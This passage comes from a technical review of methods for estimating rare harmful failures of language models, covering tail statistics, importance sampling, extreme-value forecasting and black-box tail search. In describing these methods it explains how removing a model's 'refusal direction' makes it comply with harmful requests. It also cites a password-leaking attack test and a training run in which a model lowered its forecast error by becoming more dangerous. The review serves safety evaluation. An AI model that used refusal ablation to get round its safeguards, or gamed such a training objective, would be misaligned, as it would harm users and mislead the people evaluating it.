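The published results of Abhishek and colleagues don't support their claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have similar means, and their expected shortfalls differ by only 8%. They are also the only two models whose order changes when models are ranked by expected shortfall instead of the mean. The ratio between the worst and best models is larger for the mean (nearly 14 to 1) than for the expected shortfall (5 to 1).

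The mean did not show how concentrated the risk was. Trimming the worst 5% of prompts would remove more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured risk but less than a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's. The eleven models would still rank in the same order as under the mean, so the ranking alone would not show what the trim had removed.

The log scale also removes some of the protection that a 0 to 1 scale provides. Abhishek and colleagues introduced it because ten of the eleven models had an expected shortfall above 0.96 on the original scale, which left little room to compare them. On the log scale, moving from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much risk as moving from 0 to 0.9, so small differences between judges' ratings near the top can have large effects. The scale stops at about 13.8, so one prompt could in principle move the expected shortfall by about 0.3, slightly more than the gap between Gemini 1.5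 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Abhishek and colleagues describe the scores as meaningful mainly for their order, but expected shortfall is an average, so it also depends on the distances between scores. Stretching the top of the scale can change which of two models has the higher expected shortfall without changing which has the higher 95% quantile.

The ranking seems fairly stable across the settings tested. It stayed the same when the researchers changed the weight on the most severe judge, and it changed little when they averaged the worst 10% or 2.5% of prompts instead. When they repeatedly resampled the prompts, they could reliably separate only 80% of model pairs, so they recommend sorting models into risk tiers rather than an exact order.

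Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested, and the study did not check the scores against human ratings. A model could also score well by refusing to answer. Because each model answered each prompt only once, a prompt that produces a harmful answer one time in fifty had a 98% chance of looking safe.

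## How can failures rarer than the test sample be measured?

Expected shortfall, like any other summary of test scores, can only include failures that occurred during the test. But a test without failures still puts an upper limit on the plausible failure rate. If a model fails with probability p on each output, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this chance less than 5%. The highest p that remains is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

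A perfect record over 1,000 outputs is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day for a model that answers a million similar queries a day. The evaluator would need about three million outputs without a failure to lower that limit to one failure a day. Trimming would make the limit wrong, because if the test had 40 failures and the evaluator removed them, the 3/n rule would still give about 0.3%, although the true rate is probably around 4%.

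A similar rule applies to graded harm scores. The highest of n scores is below the 99.9% quantile only if every score is, which happens with probability 0.999ⁿ. This probability drops below 5% at n = 2,995, so the evaluator needs at least that many outputs to use the highest score as an upper limit for the 99.9% quantile with 95% confidence. The evaluator needs 299 outputs for the 99% quantile and 59 for the 95% quantile. If the evaluator trims the top 5% of the 2,995 scores, the highest one left is the 150th highest of the original scores, which is close to the 95% quantile and can't be used as an upper limit for the 99.9% quantile.

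These limits hold only for the distribution the evaluator sampled, and only if the outputs are independent. Suppose 300 prompts with ten outputs each produce no failures. The limit is 0.1% if all 3,000 outputs are independent, but 1% if each prompt either always fails or never does, because the test then has only 300 independent observations.

Rewording the prompts also changes the distribution. Angell and colleagues sampled 100 outputs for each of 100 harmful requests, then repeated the test with the most harmful rewordings they had found. The share of requests with at least one harmful output rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

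### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling can measure a rare failure with far fewer outputs. The evaluator draws outputs from a version of the model that fails often, then corrects for how much less often the original model would have written them. Angell and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. They average the model's internal activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones. The difference between the averages gives a "refusal direction".
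2. They partly remove this direction from the activations while the model writes, so that it refuses less often.
3. They keep the altered model close to the original, either by blending the two models' token probabilities or by letting the altered model write only the opening and the original write the rest. An automatic search on a tenth of the requests chooses the settings.
4. They draw k outputs from the resulting model, have a judge mark the harmful ones, and weight each of those by its relative likelihood under the original model.

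The estimate of the query risk, which is the probability that the original model gives a harmful output to one particular prompt, is:

query risk ≈ (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model writes output xᵢ, q(xᵢ) is the probability that the less safe one does, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 outputs and the less safe version gives one half the time. Each harmful output from the less safe version then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 250 of 500 outputs from that version are harmful, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which is correct. Five hundred outputs from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

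Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against the 10,000 outputs per request from their repeated-sampling experiment. They report that importance sampling matched the accuracy of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and that 500 outputs were enough to estimate a risk of about one in 10,000. The advantage was larger for flattery than for made-up facts, because flattery was rarer.

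The check left out requests that produced no harmful output in 10,000 attempts, so it can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's risk at five in a trillion and Qwen2.5-7B's at exactly zero. Estimates that low may only mean that the less safe version never wrote the harmful answers that the original model was most likely to give.

### The weights have outliers too

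Suppose the original model gives a second, unusual kind of harmful answer, also once in 10,000 outputs, but the less safe version gives it only once in 1,000.

| Output | Original model | Less safe version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual harmful answer | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 |
| Unusual harmful answer | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1 |

The true risk is now 0.0002. About 61% of tests with 500 outputs would contain no unusual answer and give an estimate of about 0.0001, half the true risk. A test with one unusual answer would give about 0.0003, and that one output would account for two-thirds of the estimate. The estimator is right on average, but in this example it is usually too low.

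Trimming the large weight would make the result vary less from run to run, but removing or reducing any harmful output's weight biases the estimate downwards, because harmful outputs can only add to it. Trimming the highest 5% of the weights would remove every unusual answer and give about 0.00009. Capping weights at 0.01 would give an average of 0.00011. When one weight dominates, it is better to draw more outputs, or to find a less safe version that gives the unusual answer more often.

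Large weights are hard to avoid in long outputs because the weight is the product of the probability ratios for every token. If the original model is 5% more likely than the altered one to choose each of 200 tokens, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Letting the original model finish the answer helps because every token after the switch has a ratio of 1. Averaging the two models' probabilities for each token also helps because no ratio can then exceed 2. Removing more of the refusal direction produces more harmful outputs but also a greater mismatch between the models, so the least safe version isn't necessarily the best one to sample from.

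### Extrapolating from the less safe model

An evaluator can also avoid using the weights. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend Qwen 3 4B with a version whose refusal direction has been removed, and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly as the blend approached the original model. If a blend that is 60% original complies 10% of the time and one that is 80% original complies 1% of the time, extending the line gives an estimate of 0.1% for the original.

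The method was tested on HarmBench requests that the original model had refused in all 100 attempts. The task was to identify which requests that model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer outputs, and it did better than importance sampling.

That comparison put importance sampling at a disadvantage, because Pernice and Aranguri sampled directly from the fully altered model, without the blending, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights. It also tested how well each method ranked requests by risk, which doesn't require accurate probabilities. The straight line is an empirical pattern in one small model, and they warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

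*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) compared ways to estimate how often random inputs would make small models choose a particular token. Importance sampling over inputs beat extrapolating from the models' internal scores, and both beat plain sampling.

### Forecasting the worst query in a deployment

A developer also needs to know how dangerous the worst query among millions will be. The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* estimates this from the most dangerous queries in a much smaller test. The researchers convert the query risk p of each test query to a score:

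ψ = −log(−log p)

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them:

log(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

The worst of n queries should score near the point where this share is 1/n, so its forecast score is −(log n + b)/a. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line for many distributions, though not all.

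Suppose one test query in 100 has a risk above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a risk above one in 10,000. A line through these two points gives the following forecasts.

| Number of queries | Forecast risk of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A test that samples one output for each of 1,000 such queries would almost certainly find no failures, but the same queries contain enough information for a forecast.

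The researchers tested the method on Anthropic models, using requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores.

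The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If that figure and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling. In a smaller test, they sampled outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the worst query's risk would exceed 50%.

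Trimming deletes the data this method needs. In a test of 1,000 queries, a 5% trim removes the 50 most dangerous, including all ten that determine the line. The evaluator could fit the next ten instead, but they span a much narrower range of rarity, from 5.1% to 6% of queries rather than 0.1% to 1%. Small random differences between them would change the slope much more, and the line would have to extend further to reach the same deployment.

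Trimming outputs within each query would cause a similar problem. A query that fails three times in 100 outputs would appear to have zero risk after a 5% trim, and the logarithm of that risk would be undefined.

Angell and colleagues also tried a simpler method than extending a fitted line. They estimated the risks of 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, then used the share above a given threshold to predict the chance that at least one new request would exceed it. For example, if 1% of the test requests have a risk above 10%, the predicted chance that at least one of 100 new requests does is about 63%. The predictions were close, but the random split probably put rewordings of the same request among both the test and the new requests. Unlike the fitted line, this method also can't predict a risk higher than any in the test.

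### When the forecast fails

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why the line's forecast can be wrong. Even if the true tail is straight, the ten highest scores vary by chance, and with the usual fitting method this tends to make the forecast somewhat too high. If the tail curves, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the test is missing a rare and dangerous kind of query, the forecast will tend to be too low, and no way of fitting the other queries can reliably correct it.

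In one of their experiments, a language model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were especially effective attacks. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts will usually contain at least one.

The problem also arises with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, and the forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven. In the earlier chemical and biological tests, most forecasts were not too low, but those queries all came from one automated process, which may have made them more alike.

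The forecast can also be wrong if the queries change after the test, even if the change is too small for ordinary comparisons to detect. Suppose one query in a million is a new attack that always succeeds. The average risk per query rises by at most one in a million, but a deployment of a million queries has a 63% chance of including the attack.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of training prompts into a small "test" and a large "deployment", forecast the worst deployment scores from the test, and train the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

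A model can reduce this error by becoming more dangerous. In one run of the password game, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any training signal that would directly raise a prompt's risk. With this protection, training reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while ordinary safety training and statistical corrections to the forecast each reduced it by a factor of less than 6.

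The highest leak probability also fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as under ordinary safety training. The measure covered only the first word of the reply, so the model might have learned to leak the password later in the reply. In a separate check on models with 4 billion parameters, the original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 longer replies, and the trained model leaked it in none.

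The results on real prompts were weaker. Early training runs on the WildChat prompts ruined the models' replies. A gentler version of the training kept the replies normal and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 sets of held-out prompts. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, which is a modest gain because the error itself fell by a factor of only about 1.8.

The method also requires risk scores for a deployment-sized set of training prompts, so it mainly saves work when a developer needs many later forecasts from small tests. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on new prompts of the same kinds as the training prompts, so a model's failures under a new kind of attack could still be unpredictable.

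### Estimating rare behaviour from outputs alone

Outside evaluators usually can't alter a commercial model or read its token probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only the model's outputs.

RareTrap turns random points in a 200-dimensional space into prompts, using the vocabulary of a small open model. The evaluator sends 1,000 of these prompts to the target model and keeps the 10% with the most extreme outputs. The evaluator then makes small random changes to those prompts to produce 900 new ones, rejecting any change that makes the output less extreme than the current cutoff. Repeating this moves the sample further into the tail, which trimming would remove.

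Eshra and colleagues estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, on its medium reasoning setting, would produce an output that reached 6,000 tokens. The first three rounds used cutoffs of 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and each kept 10% of its prompts. In the fourth round, about 23% of the outputs reached 6,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.0233%. The estimate used 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with the same number would have found about one such output on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on an estimated 1.3% of prompts.

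Eshra and colleagues also tested ten open models and needed between 200 and 3,700 outputs for each estimate. They compared RareTrap with plain sampling in four cases, and RareTrap's average over five runs was consistent with the plain sampling result in all four.

Eshra and colleagues measured only overlong and repetitive outputs, not harmful ones. Length can take many values, which helps the evaluator pick out the most extreme 10%, although they note that outputs of identical length can bias the estimates. Harm scores could have many more ties. If 999 of 1,000 outputs are refusals with the same harm score, the evaluator has no meaningful way to choose which 100 to keep. To break these ties, a harm score would have to distinguish a firm refusal from one where the model nearly complied.

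The estimates also depend heavily on the artificial prompts. The estimated rate of highly repetitive outputs from Qwen3.8-27B was 5% when one small open model supplied the vocabulary and 0.09% when another did. Eshra and colleagues say that the figures allow controlled comparisons between models but don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The estimates for the commercial models are also uncertain because the same prompt can produce different outputs, so a prompt may have survived a round because of one unusually long answer.

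### Directing samples at the worst runs of an agent

A complete agent run may take many model calls, and most runs never reach the steps where the worst failures begin. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) instead restart the agent at chosen steps, aiming to estimate expected shortfall as accurately as possible with a fixed number of calls.

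A small pilot test first estimates each step's influence, σ, which measures how much the random outcome of that step affects the expected shortfall. If step g receives n_g calls, the expected squared error is approximately:

squared error ≈ Σ σ_g² / n_g

The best allocation gives each step calls in proportion to its σ. Suppose two steps have σ values of 1 and 3. With 200 calls each, the squared error is 1/200 + 9/200 = 0.05. With 100 and 300 calls, it falls to 1/100 + 9/300 = 0.04. The gain is larger when most steps don't matter. If only one of ten steps affects the worst runs, the best allocation has a tenth of the squared error of an even one.

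The method's main weakness is that the pilot can miss the rare outcome that makes a step important. When language models repeatedly reviewed their own answers to multiple-choice questions, the basic method had 38% more squared error than an even allocation for one model and 77% more for another. Bourigault and colleagues corrected this by averaging the influence-based shares with shares based on how often runs reach each step. The combined method had 6% to 9% of the even allocation's error across the six models they tested.

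The combined method had mixed results compared with complete runs. With Phi-4-mini, in a six-call review of financial calculations, its squared error was 29% to 64% of that of complete runs using the same amount of computation. Complete runs did better in a three-call version with Qwen3-4B. All the language-model tests used stored responses, so they don't show how much computing time the method would save on a live agent.

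Bourigault and colleagues also prove that aiming at the tail brings no extra benefit when failures are rare enough. If fewer than 5% of runs have any harm above the minimum, the worst 5% contains every failure plus some clean runs, so the 95% expected shortfall rises and falls exactly with the mean. The best allocation for the mean is then also best for the expected shortfall, and it is easier to learn. In 16 comparisons on the financial task, where errors were rare, a version aimed at the mean was clearly better in 15 and clearly worse in none. An evaluator may therefore do better to keep the restarts and aim at the mean when failures are rarer than the chosen tail.

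### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Access needed | Reported cost or saving | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Outputs | About 3/p outputs without a failure to rule out a rate of p | The test resembles real use |
| Importance sampling | Model weights | 10 to 20 times fewer outputs | The less safe version gives the same kinds of harmful answer |
| Extrapolation from a less safe model | Token scores from both models | Up to 30 times fewer outputs | The logarithm of the compliance rate stays on a straight line |
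| Extreme-value forecasting | Token probabilities or many outputs per query | 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast up to 90,000 | The tail is straight and the test includes every dangerous kind of query |
| RareTrap | Outputs | 200 to 3,700 outputs | The severity score is finely graded and the artificial prompts are relevant |
| Tail-influence sampling | Steps that the evaluator can restart | 36% to 71% less squared error than complete runs in one six-call task | The pilot identifies the important steps |

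The savings come from different tasks and measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Only plain sampling gives a limit that doesn't depend on a model of the tail or on finding the right outputs to start from, so it is the best choice when the evaluator can generate enough outputs.

A developer with access to the weights can combine importance sampling with extreme-value forecasting, as Angell and colleagues suggest. Importance sampling would estimate the risk of each test query, and the forecast would extrapolate from the highest risks to the scale of the deployment. For 1,000 queries, the combined method takes 500,000 outputs at 500 per query, while plain sampling takes ten million at 10,000 per query. The combined estimate would still be too low if the test lacked a dangerous kind of query.

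The methods also differ in how many failures they cause. Importance sampling and RareTrap deliberately produce severe outputs. This is usually safe for text that only a judge will read, but it could be dangerous for an agent with real tools and internet access, like the agents that acted against real organisations in AISI's exercise. Schwarzer and Niekum study forecasting partly because of this danger, since forecasting can work from a test with no failures.
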